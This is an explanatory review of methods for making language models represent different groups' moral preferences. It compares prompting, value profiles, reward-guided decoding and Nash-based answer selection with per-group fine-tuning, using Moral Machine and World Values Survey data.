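# Representing diverse moral preferences in language models: inference-time methods compared with per-group fine-tuning

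## What does it mean for a model to represent a group's moral preferences?

People in different countries and communities make different moral judgements, but a large language model comes out of training with one set of default answers to moral questions. Researchers who want a model to serve many groups can take two broad approaches. Inference-time methods change the model's output while it runs, without changing the model itself. Per-group fine-tuning trains the model further to produce a separate version for each group. Whether either approach works depends on what "representing" a group means, and researchers use the word in more than one sense.

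A self-driving car's brakes have failed, and it will kill either a boy or an elderly man. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) put this dilemma and many like it to 19 language models. Millions of people had already answered similar ones in an online experiment, the Moral Machine. According to KQED's *Should self driving cars have ethics*, people everywhere leaned towards sparing the young, but the preference was much stronger in a group of countries that includes France. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese prefer killing pedestrians over passengers when autonomous cars fail* places Japan and China at the other end, and even reports that their respondents preferred to spare the old. Because the two accounts disagree on which age group those respondents favoured, the safer reading is that French and Japanese respondents differ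 in how strongly they favour the boy. A model that receives the dilemma in English, without being told who is asking, can't adjust its answer for French or Japanese users. If it spares the boy nearly every time, its answers are closer to French preferences than to Japanese ones.

### Changing the model and changing its output

A language model contains billions of numbers, its weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same from one user to the next. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token it could write next, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. When only two answers matter, say A for the boy and B for the man, the formula depends on nothing but the gap between their logits:

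$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_A - z_B)}}$$

Suppose the logits are 3.0 and 1.0. The gap is 2.0, so the model picks the boy with probability 0.88. A developer who wants an answer closer to Japanese opinion can subtract 1.2 from the gap after the model computes it, which lowers the probability to 0.69. The developer could also add a sentence about Japan to the input, since the model computes its logits from that text. Both are inference-time methods because they leave the weights unchanged, so the next user still gets the original model.

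Fine-tuning reaches the same 0.69 by training the model on answers from Japan until the weights themselves produce the smaller gap. Training starts from the base model, meaning the model before any adjustment for a group. It can change all of the base model's weights, or it can leave them fixed and add a small set of new ones, called an adapter (usually LoRA). The developer then swaps adapters to switch between groups.

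### Three aims, and whose answers count

Wu and Bodhwani (2026) survey 70 works in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* and sort the field by three aims. The car dilemma can illustrate all three, using a hypothetical country where 65% of people would spare the boy and 35% would spare the man.

Under steerable pluralism, the model should answer faithfully from a specified perspective. If the model is told to answer as someone who believes elders come first, it should spare the man and give reasons that such a person would recognise. A change in the output is not enough to show that the model represents the perspective faithfully, because it might be shifting towards a stereotype.

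Distributional pluralism asks for the right frequencies. Over a hundred runs the model should spare the boy about 65 times. Wu and Bodhwani write this as

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ an answer, $g$ the group, $M$ the model and $H$ the humans. The right-hand side is itself an estimate from a sample.

Under Overton pluralism, a single response should cover the range of views that people hold or find defensible, such as that the boy has more years ahead of him, that the old have earned deference, or that age should not count at all. The share of people who hold a view doesn't matter, so a defensible view held by 5% still belongs in the response.

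A model can meet one aim but miss another. A model that always answers "the boy" for this country gives the majority's answer but leaves out the view of the other third of the population, a failure called flattening. A model that splits its answers 65 to 35 may still do badly when a user asks for the elders-first view. Varied answers alone are also little proof that a model is faithful, because a faithful model of a population that mostly agrees would mostly give the same answer.

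A claim about any of these aims is incomplete unless it names its human reference, the people whose recorded judgements define success. Wu and Bodhwani show why with a made-up case, adapted here to the car example. Suppose a country has equal numbers of young and old people, and 80% of the young and 20% of the old would spare the boy. A model that reverses these figures matches the national average of 50% but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. So "this model represents Japan" could be true of the national average and false of every age group. Narrower references may have too little data, because a survey of a thousand people may include only a few dozen from one age band of one religion.

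Research that takes a country or region as the reference has mostly studied steerable and distributional pluralism. Among the 29 papers that met their stricter criteria, Wu and Bodhwani count seven such cases of steerable pluralism, ten of distributional pluralism and none of Overton pluralism.

### Where the recorded answers come from

The car dilemma comes from the largest collection of moral choices, *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad and colleagues. The experiment varied nine factors in crash scenarios, including age, sex, fitness, social status, the number of lives and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) reports that 2.3 million participants in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million choices. About 130 countries had at least 100 respondents. The participants were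 visitors to a website, not a sample selected from each country's population, so a country's results describe only those of its people who took part.

Jin and colleagues turned the experiment into a test for language models, MultiTP. They kept six of the attributes (species, number of lives, age, fitness, social status and gender), wrote 460 short English scenarios and used Google Translate to translate them into 107 languages. They present each scenario with the options in both orders, because a model may favour whichever comes first, and this gives 98,440 prompts in total. Models also tend to refuse such questions, so the prompt supplies the start of the answer, up to "it should save", and leaves the model to finish. Because the human answers are grouped by country and the model's by language, Jin and colleagues weight the model's answers in each language by its number of speakers in a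 country. They concede that this is rough, because the method cannot distinguish Mexican Spanish from the Spanish of Spain.

The World Values Survey (WVS) is slower and more careful than the Moral Machine. It has run seven waves since 1981, and the latest (2017–2022) covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each. Its questions cover religion, politics, family and ethics. In one block, people rate how justifiable various kinds of conduct are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Unlike the Moral Machine, the survey covers issues that people face in their own lives.

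Two further datasets turn opinion surveys into multiple-choice questions for models. GlobalOpinionQA gives the distribution of answers for each country. OpinionQA gives it for demographic groups within the United States, so it can serve as a reference for groups smaller than a nation.

### Measuring agreement

The basic quantity in the Moral Machine is the average marginal component effect (AMCE). *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the average change in the probability of a choice when one factor changes, say from old to young, and the others stay constant. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots* gives the example of a worldwide AMCE of 0.49 for sparing the young, which means the younger party was 49 percentage points more likely to survive than the older one.

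MultiTP studies put the AMCE on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) convert it with $(1 + \text{AMCE})/2$, so 0.49 becomes 0.745, the share of cases in which people spare the young. A value of 0.5 means no preference. The public Moral Machine website uses another scale, which gives 0 to the country with the weakest preference and 1 to the country with the strongest. A 0 on that scale does not mean indifference, and reading it that way exaggerates the differences between countries.

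Six such rates, one for each attribute, describe a country, and six describe a model. The misalignment score (MIS) of Jin and colleagues is the straight-line distance between the two:

$$\text{MIS} = \sqrt{\sum_{d=1}^{6} (m_d - h_d)^2}$$

Here $m_d$ is the model's rate on attribute $d$ and $h_d$ the human one. Zero is a perfect match and the maximum is $\sqrt{6}$, about 2.45. With invented numbers:

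| Spares | People | Model | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| humans over pets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| more lives over fewer | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| young over old | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| high status over low | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| fit over unfit | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| women over men | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.01 |

The squares add up to 0.11, and the root is 0.33.

A weakness of MIS is that a model can score better just by being less confident. In the same invented country, a model that flips a coin on every question has a rate of 0.5 throughout and an MIS of 0.48. A model that always takes the majority's side has a rate of 1 throughout and an MIS of 0.82, which is worse because lower scores are better. This also happens in real tests. Dao-Sy and colleagues divided the logit gaps of Phi-4, a mid-sized open model from Microsoft, by eight, which makes every decision less confident and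 adds no information about any country. Its average MIS over 20 countries fell from 0.454 to 0.381.

Mode match has the opposite bias. It is the share of questions on which the model prefers the group's most common answer, regardless of strength of preference, so the always-majority model scores 100%.

For questions with several possible answers, researchers often use the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares whole distributions. If $P$ is the group's distribution, $Q$ the model's and $M$ the average of the two, then

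$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2 \frac{Q_i}{M_i}}$$

The Jensen-Shannon distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Some papers instead report its square, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so figures from different papers may not be directly comparable. If a group splits 55 to 45 between two answers, a model that splits 95 to 5 in the same direction has the right majority answer but a distance of 0.41. The distance is only 0.09 for a model that splits 45 to 55, even though it favors the wrong answer. Which model represents the group better depends on whether the aim is to match the majority's verdict or the spread of opinion.

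All of these measures score agreement with recorded answers. They cannot show whether those answers are right, or who may choose the answers a model should match. Where respondents favoured executives over homeless people, a model lowers its MIS by favouring executives too. For this reason, Jin and colleagues call their human data descriptive rather than prescriptive, and Dao-Sy and colleagues add that a good score does not show that a majority's preference ought to govern a decision.

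### Whose answers the defaults resemble

The best evidence on unadjusted models comes from Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. They gave eight models 144 opinion questions from the latest WVS wave, asked each model what percentage it would assign to every option, and compared the answers with the real percentages in all 66 countries and regions. Scores run from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning a closer match. The scoring reflects the order of the options, so mistaking "strongly agree" for "agree" lowers the score less than mistaking it for "disagree". GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862, but no model was equally close to every country.

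The per-country figures for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, range from 0.897 for the United States down to 0.786 for Egypt. On a question with four options, this means the model's answers are on average about a third of a step from American opinion and about two thirds of a step from Egyptian opinion. China is among the six countries that the model matches worst.

Some countries are easy to match because their people's views are close to the average across countries. Liu and colleagues checked for this by scoring the average of all countries' answers as if it were a model's. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as that average did, some developed countries better, and most countries worse, including Myanmar, Egypt and Libya.

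*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an older test with a similar result, in which five GPT models all gave answers close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. But *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 matched Chinese values better than American or Arab ones, and it warns that forced-choice answers can shift with small changes in the prompt. As for causes, Liu and colleagues suspect the large amount of English and Spanish text online, while *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* points to the Western annotators whose ratings shape a model late in training. Both explanations are plausible, but neither accounts for why DeepSeek-R1's answers are also close to Mongolia's.

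A model's default moral views are distinct from its knowledge of the views held in a named country. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) asked 20 models how acceptable various behaviours are in a given country. The correlation with survey answers averaged 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest. Those models are mostly old now, but *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) puts a similar question to newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Such studies bear on whether a model could represent a country's views if asked, but a model might do that well and still have an American default.

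On survey questions about values, models' lean towards the United States and a few other countries is well supported, but results from crash dilemmas are less consistent. Jin and colleagues found only three models with an overall misalignment score (MIS) below 0.6, and for most models they found no significant link between misalignment and the number of people who speak a language. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the closest to human answers overall, scored 0.38 in Chinese and 0.58 in English. Dao-Sy and colleagues tested models in each country's own language. Unadjusted Phi-4 came closest to Brazil (0.274) and Germany (0.302) and was furthest from Ethiopia (0.615). Its score for the United States was 0.497, worse than the 20-country average. Llama 3.3 70B matched Japan and Brazil best. Because the prompt language changes with the country, these scores mix two effects, and they come from models well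 behind the current frontier. They are still evidence against assuming that every default is American. In crash dilemmas, a model can be far from nearly everyone, often because its choices vary too little. GPT-4o Mini, the worst match in the study by Jin and colleagues, always spared humans over animals, while people do not.

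## How can a prompt make a model answer as a group would?

The simplest way to change a model's default answers is to change its prompt. Prompts differ a lot in how much evidence about the group they contain. A label such as "Egyptian" contains none, so the model has to rely on what it learned about Egyptians in training. A richer prompt might include judgements that members of the group made.

### Naming the group

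In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of naming a country in a prompt. They asked four models 101 questions from the latest World Values Survey (WVS) for each of 13 countries, in a language used in that country's survey. One prompt contained only the question. The others added "I am from Egypt", "Answer as if you are from Egypt" (a persona prompt) or "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?" (a forecast).

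Their score is the difference between two distances, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{gain} = d(B, H) - d(R, H)$$

$H$ is the distribution of people's answers, $B$ is the model's answer to the plain English question, and $R$ is its answer to the prompt under test. A positive gain means the prompt moved the model's answer closer to those of people in that country.

| Model | Language only | "I am from…" | Persona | Forecast |
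|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The forecast did best for three models and tied with the persona for Claude. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that the forecast prompt changes the task. Asking what Egyptians would answer draws on the model's knowledge of Egypt, while the other prompts ask for the model's own answer and give Egypt as a hint. The forecast may be better than these results show, because every prompt ended by telling the model to pick the option closest to "your view" if it was unsure. Gemini's figure deserves less weight because it gave a usable answer to only 79% of the forecast questions, against 97% for GPT-5.4.

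Even with the best prompt, GPT-5.4's forecasts only cut the distance from 0.343 to 0.270. Part of the remaining distance is unavoidable, because the study's 21,008 answers work out at one per model, prompt, country and question, and a single answer can't match a population that disagrees. On a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", the median respondent's answer gets the best possible score. So the study shows whether a label moves a model towards the middle of a country's opinion, but not whether the model captures how divided the country is.

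The gains were largest for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and on questions about religion. They were small for Britain, Canada and the United States (0.010 to 0.025 for GPT-5.4), and Qwen3's forecasts for those three countries moved away from public opinion. A label seems to give the model a rough picture of a country, which helps when the country differs from the model's default in obvious ways but helps less with finer points. GPT-5.4 ranked countries roughly correctly on religiosity, but it overestimated the trust in institutions that Indians report and failed to predict the high trust that Chinese respondents report.

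### When a label moves the model too far

A label doesn't specify how much a group differs from others, and the model can exaggerate the difference. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, using 10,000 crash scenarios and three models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2). They assigned each model a persona, for example with "You are a conservative person", and instructed it to mirror that person's knowledge and abilities. The 14 personas formed seven opposed pairs, one each for age, education, gender, income, politics, religion and culture.

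For each persona, they computed the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of each of the nine Moral Machine factors, then measured the straight-line distance between the AMCEs of the two personas in a pair, as the misalignment score does for a model and a country. They did the same for the matching groups of Moral Machine respondents. An accurate pair of personas would be about as far apart as the two groups are.

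GPT-4o's political personas were 0.48 apart, equivalent to a shift of 16 percentage points in each of the nine preferences. Conservative and progressive people made very similar choices, differing less than old and young people or men and women did. Overall, the distances between the models' personas were larger than those between groups of people, and the increase was sharpest for politics.

Much of GPT-4o's shift concerned social status. Its conservative persona tended to save people of high status and its progressive persona tended to save people of low status, although no group of respondents in the study reversed a preference in this way. As a result, GPT-4o was further from progressive respondents when it played a progressive (1.16) than from respondents in general when it had no persona (0.85). However, GPT-4o came closer to older respondents when it played an older person (0.71),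 and GPT-3.5 improved on its no-persona score with 13 of the 14 personas.

One plausible cause is that training text links politics to views on status and authority, and the models apply this link to car crashes, where real conservatives and progressives mostly agree. The labels may also be too blunt, since many respondents placed themselves near the middle of the political scale, while "a conservative person" suggests someone clearly on one side.

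These models are old, and Kim and colleagues used only one wording of the instruction, though small changes in wording can change a model's answers. Llama 2's results are especially weak evidence because it made a clear choice in only 7% of scenarios as a conservative and 6% as a very religious person. The GPT-4o result is stronger evidence because the model answered more than 90% of the scenarios under both political personas. Overshoot of this kind is close to stereotyping.

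### Asking in the group's language

A developer can also translate the prompt. Even without a description of the group, a question in German may draw more on what German speakers have written. Liu and colleagues tested translation with eight languages and ten countries in their study of models' defaults. They chose countries where the WVS used only one language and took the questions from its official translations. They compared English with the local language for three kinds of prompt: the question alone, a persona prompt, and a persona prompt with five examples of how people in the country had answered. The scores below are averages over eight models, and 1 is a perfect match.

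| Prompt | China, in English | China, in Chinese | Germany, in English | Germany, in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.841 | 0.861 |
| Persona | 0.836 | 0.859 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| Persona and examples | 0.860 | 0.877 | 0.858 | 0.890 |

Across all countries, models and kinds of prompt, using the local language helped in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. On its own, it did about as well as an English persona prompt, and for China it did worse than English examples. The best scores came from adding it to the other methods. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the local language steers models more effectively than existing methods is therefore broader than their figures support. The local language also mattered less for GPT-5, the strongest model. With a persona prompt, using Chinese raised its score by only 0.003, and using German raised it by almost nothing.

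Wedgwood and colleagues found even less benefit from translation alone, which moved three of the four models slightly away from the people they should have matched. Differences between the studies could explain this. Liu and colleagues asked models for the percentage of people who would choose each option, while Wedgwood and colleagues asked for one answer. Wedgwood and colleagues also compared the language-only answers with those of everyone who took the survey in that language, so their Spanish target combines several countries. The newer models may also react less to language.

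Writing a prompt in the local language therefore seems useful when the prompt also names the country, but it is a poor substitute for naming it, since several countries can share a language. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating country, language and values as interchangeable proxies for culture. Using a model built around the local language does not guarantee a closer match to local opinion either. When Wedgwood and colleagues asked for forecasts, the answers from Jais-2-8B, a small Arabic-centred model, moved away from opinion in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco (−0.022), while those from GPT-5.4 moved closer (0.114).

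### Writing out the group's values

A prompt can include a written value profile, which describes what people in a group care about and how much. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) derived such profiles from AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and strangers judge it. One dilemma concerns a parent of two who can afford to pay for a brother's graduate school but would rather not. The dataset contains 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgements, each with a verdict and a reason. Russo and colleagues asked models for as many judgements of each dilemma as people had given, then compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts from models with the share from people.

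The models matched people's verdicts well when people agreed with each other. On the most divisive dilemmas, the GPT models' shares differed from people's by about 34 percentage points, and even the best models often stuck to one verdict. The models also drew on a narrower range of values in their reasons. Their top ten values made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten, and autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions but 5.5% of people's. When prompts gave the model an age and gender, in proportions that matched the forum's users, it did worse than GPT models with no persona.

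Russo and colleagues' remedy, Dynamic Moral Profiling, gives the model a different set of values each time it judges a dilemma:

1. Count how often each of 60 values, such as loyalty or privacy, appears in people's reasons. The resulting shares are $G_0$.
2. For each topic, estimate separate shares with $G_t \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha G_0)$. A Dirichlet distribution produces sets of shares that add up to 1, and a larger $\alpha$ keeps each topic closer to $G_0$.
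3. For each dilemma, draw one profile from the topic's shares for every human judgement. A profile might contain three values, with weights that add up to 1.
4. Put one profile in each prompt and tell the model to judge by it alone.

In the graduate-school dilemma, one profile might give most weight to parental responsibility, which favours refusing to pay, while another might give most weight to family solidarity, which counts against refusing. The profiles contain no verdicts, so the model still has to infer one from the values.

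Without profiles, the best method was pooling the verdicts of many models, which left an average gap of 22 percentage points between models and people. Profiles reduced the gap to 8 points, and from 31 to 5 on the most divisive dilemmas. The share of the models' top ten values fell from 81.6% to 51.3%. The profiles came from reasons that people gave for these same dilemmas, so the 300 new dilemmas are a fairer test. On those, the gap fell from 24 points to 11. The detail of the list seems to matter, since profiles built on the six broad categories of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of moral judgement, brought no improvement. The setting of $\alpha$ also seems to matter, since the gap was 8 points when $\alpha$ was 10, but 18 when it was 1 and 14 when it was 50.

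Russo and colleagues also merged several profiles into a single reply, which comes close to Overton pluralism. A hundred readers rated these replies more pluralistic than ordinary ones (4.46 versus 4.11 on a seven-point scale), but preferred them only 51.6% of the time.

These are the values of an English-speaking internet forum, and a developer who wanted profiles for Japan would need reasons from people in Japan. *ValuesRAG* instead retrieves cultural and demographic knowledge drawn from the WVS and adds it to the prompt at inference time. Long profiles create what *PICACO* describes as an instruction bottleneck. When one prompt contains conflicting values, such as stimulation and tradition, models have trouble reconciling them and may follow them only in part. Russo and colleagues spread the values over many short profiles, which may avoid some of this problem, but a user who sees one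 reply then gets only one profile's view.

### Showing the model what members decided

The most direct way for a prompt to show a group's views is to include examples of its members' judgements. The prompt gives a few questions with the group's answers, then a new question for the model to answer in the same way. *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (2024) found that examples influence a model's behaviour more than the prompt's instructions or format do, though it studied general alignment, not groups.

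Five examples do not always help. In Liu and colleagues' English prompts, adding the examples raised the average score for China from 0.836 to 0.860 but lowered it for Germany from 0.861 to 0.858. DeepSeek-R1's score for Germany fell from 0.888 to 0.858. A few questions can misrepresent a country, so a developer has to choose them carefully.

The usual method is to pick the past cases that most resemble the new question. Chen, Feng and colleagues point out in *SPICA* that this ignores how values differ between groups. Suppose a user asks whether a son may move his mother into a care home against her wishes. The most similar past case could be one on which every group agreed, and the model would learn nothing from it about this group in particular. A less similar case, about a daughter who takes a job abroad, might show that this group puts duty to parents first where others don't.

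SPICA combines a scenario bank of past cases, a retrieval step that selects cases based on differences between groups as well as similarity to the question, and a prompt template that presents the selected cases to the model. Chen and colleagues evaluated it with input from 544 people in four demographic groups. To use group differences this way, a developer needs several groups' judgements of comparable cases, much more data than a label or a translation requires.

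### Letting software choose the prompt

In online prompt routing, software picks an instruction for each query from a fixed pool and learns from the results which ones work. In *Steering Frozen LLMs*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) built such a router for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, without changing the model's weights. The router chooses from 90 system prompts, which are instructions the model reads before the user's question.

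The router assigns a new query to one of 50 clusters of similar queries, checks how the instructions have performed there, and chooses the instruction $a$ with the highest value of

$$w\,U(a) + (1 - w)\,S(a)$$

$U(a)$ and $S(a)$ are estimates of how useful and how safe the answer will be. Both include a bonus for instructions that the router has rarely tried, so that it keeps testing them. The operator sets the weight $w$ between 0 and 1. A service for children would use a low $w$, and a creative-writing tool would use a higher one.

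After the model answers, a reward model (a model that scores how well a response fits a given set of preferences) rates the answer's usefulness, and a guard model rates its safety. The router uses both scores to update its estimates. It also shares results between clusters, but only if their usefulness and safety scores are both similar. A router that compared only wording could apply what it learned from "How to make a cake" to "How to make a bomb", or the reverse, because the two prompts are worded similarly.

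Zhang and colleagues report that their router earned 5% more total reward than the strongest competing method. In one test of 5,000 queries, it barely beat a simpler rule that mostly reuses the best instruction so far, scoring 2,623 points against 2,620. It did better on a separate set of queries, where its choices fell short of the best available instruction by 0.270 on average, compared with 0.308 for the simpler rule.

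The router learns from two scoring models, not from members of a group, and $w$ only sets the balance between usefulness and safety. Zhang and colleagues present routing as a way to follow norms that vary between communities, but two communities that want equally safe answers and disagree about duties to parents would get the same instructions. To represent them, a developer would have to replace the scores with ratings from members of each community, or with a reward model trained on such ratings.

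## How can rewards or smaller models guide the text as it is generated?

Besides helping a router pick a prompt, a reward model trained on a group's ratings can score whole answers or possible next tokens. The developer can use these scores to raise the probability of text that the group rates highly. Many fine-tuning methods use reward models for the same purpose. In theory, guiding generation and fine-tuning lead to the same probabilities, but the methods differ in how they approximate them.

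### One target for training and decoding

Researchers call a model's probabilities over answers its policy. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the base model's probability of writing answer $y$, and $r(y)$ the reward that the group's reward model gives it. A policy $\pi$ that maximised reward alone would always give the top-scoring answer, even where the reward model is wrong. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the base model:

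$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they separate, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalises that separation. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* that this objective underlies both reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimisation, two common ways of fine-tuning.

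The best policy follows in two steps. First, define a candidate:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then rewrite the objective in terms of it:

$$\beta \log Z \;-\; \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

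Suppose a user asks whether a daughter should take a job abroad when her mother needs care. The base model assigns probability 0.7 to "go" and 0.3 to "stay". The group's reward model gives "go" a reward of 0 and "stay" a reward of 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The multipliers are $e^0 = 1$ and $e^2 = 7.39$, so the products are 0.70 and 2.22. Dividing by their sum gives 0.24 for "go" and 0.76 for "stay". A policy that always chose "stay" would get a higher average reward (1 instead of 0.76), but its total after the penalty would be 0.40, compared with 0.54 for the best policy.

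The reward adds $r/\beta$ to an answer's logit, which is 2 points for "stay" in this example. Training on rewards approximates $\pi^*$ once, in the weights, while decoding approximates it again for each query. The equivalence doesn't cover fine-tuning that only imitates a group's answers, because such fine-tuning has no explicit reward.

The formula also gives the reward needed to match a divided group. Suppose 65% of the group would say "go" and 35% "stay", and the developer uses those shares as the rewards. With the same $\beta$, the policy outputs "go" 81% of the time, because the base model already favours "go" and the reward increases its probability further. To reproduce the group's distribution $H$, the reward would have to be $\beta \log(H/\pi_0)$, which favours "stay" by 0.11. A reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer doesn't measure this difference from the base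 model, so even an accurate one can fail at distributional pluralism.

### Mixing two groups' rewards

A second group gives "go" a reward of 1 and "stay" a reward of 0. A policy for this group alone answers "go" with probability 0.95. If the developer averages the two groups' rewards, their opposite preferences cancel out and each answer gets 0.5. Equal rewards don't change the base model's probabilities, so the model returns to its default of 0.7 and 0.3, which neither group chose.

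Averaging the two policies gives a different result, with "stay" at 0.41. This is the right method for reproducing a population split equally between the two groups, provided each policy accurately represents its group. Averaging rewards makes more sense when the groups need one shared answer. If both groups give "take your mother with you" a reward of 0.6, that compromise has the highest average reward at equal weights.

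But if both groups give the compromise 0.4, averaging can't rank it first under any weighting, because one of the two original answers always scores at least 0.5. Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *ProSocialAlign* that weighted sums miss some of the possible trade-offs and can't enforce a hard rule. A rule against advising people to abandon a dependent would be one more term in the sum, and a high enough score elsewhere could outweigh it.

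### Choosing among finished answers

In best-of-n selection, the model writes $n$ answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer returns the one with the highest score. In the two-answer example, this method returns "stay" unless all $n$ answers are "go", so the probability of "stay" is $1 - 0.7^n$. With four answers that is 0.76, the same as under the ideal policy. With sixteen it is 0.997, so the method almost never returns "go", the group's other view.

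Best-of-n departs from the ideal policy because it uses only the ranking of the answers, not how far apart their rewards are. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) illustrates the problem with three answers. The table gives the probabilities for four drafts and compares them with those of an ideal policy that moves equally far from the base model.

| Answer | Reward | Base model | Best of four | Ideal policy |
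|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.016 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Second | 0.164 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Third | 0.820 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.34 |

Best-of-n returns the second answer half the time, although that answer is only slightly better than the first. Best-of-n's average reward is 0.24, compared with 0.32 for the ideal policy. It needs around 50 drafts to close this gap, at which point it returns the third answer 92% of the time.

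Soft best-of-n fixes much of this. It also draws $n$ answers, but picks one at random with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. In the job example, it picks "stay" with probability 0.61 for four drafts and 0.73 for sixteen, approaching the ideal 0.76. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The developer can set $\beta$ as well as $n$. A numerical test in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) confirms that a very small $\beta$ gives ordinary best-of-n and a very large one gives the base model.

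Neither version can select an answer that the base model doesn't write. If the base model writes an answer with probability $p$, the chance that it appears at least once in $n$ drafts is $1 - (1-p)^n$. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) uses this quantity to bound how far best-of-n can move from the base model. If the model expresses a small community's view once in a thousand answers, a set of 64 drafts has only a 6% chance of including it, however highly the community rates it.

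### When a group's preferences form a cycle

Both forms of best-of-n need one score per answer, and some groups have preferences that no set of scores can describe. Suppose a third of a group ranks the daughter's options, from best to worst, as go, bring her mother, stay. Another third ranks them bring her mother, stay, go, and the last third ranks them stay, go, bring her mother. Each person's ranking is consistent, but two thirds of the group prefer going to bringing her mother, two thirds prefer bringing her mother to staying, and two thirds prefer staying to going.

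The usual reward model is a Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the share of people who prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Here "go" would need a higher score than "bring", "bring" a higher score than "stay", and "stay" a higher score than "go", which is impossible. The closest fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

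Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, replace the scores with comparisons. Their Best-of-Nash method has four steps:

1. The base model writes $N$ answers.
2. For every pair, a preference model estimates the share of people who would prefer one answer to the other.
3. A program finds the mix of answers that no single answer beats more than half the time. This is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each pick an answer and the preferred one wins.
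4. The developer draws the reply from that mix.

For the cyclic group, the mix gives each option a probability of one third. A second version, Nash Mirror Descent, reaches a similar mix with less computation once the comparisons have been made. It starts with equal probabilities and repeatedly multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{w/\beta}$, where $w$ is that answer's chance of beating the current mix. This is the reward-weighted formula with $w$ as the reward, which changes each round.

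A Nash equilibrium doesn't generally match a group's spread of opinion. If 65% prefer "go" to "stay" and these are the only options, the equilibrium is to answer "go" every time. The method solves cycles, but in an ordinary disagreement like this one it leaves out the minority's answer, just as majority voting does.

Hosseini and colleagues tested the methods by having another language model compare their answers with reference answers, counting a draw as half a win. With 64 drafts from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, Best-of-Nash raised the win rate from 62.9% to 73.5% on summaries of Reddit posts. On two sets of general requests, it raised the rate from 44.1% to 68.8% and from 23.9% to 48.8%. Nash Mirror Descent came within about two percentage points of Best-of-Nash on all three tests.

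On the Reddit summaries, both inference-time methods matched the same Llama model fine-tuned with direct preference optimisation. That fine-tuned model had been trained on the two sets of general requests, not on the summaries. A second comparison with fine-tuning used general requests and a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B. Here, the fine-tuned model was trained with the same preference model that the inference-time methods used for selection.

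| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Base model | 34.2% |
| Fine-tuned for a Nash equilibrium | 41.5% |
| Best-of-Nash | 50.5% |
| Nash Mirror Descent | 52.0% |

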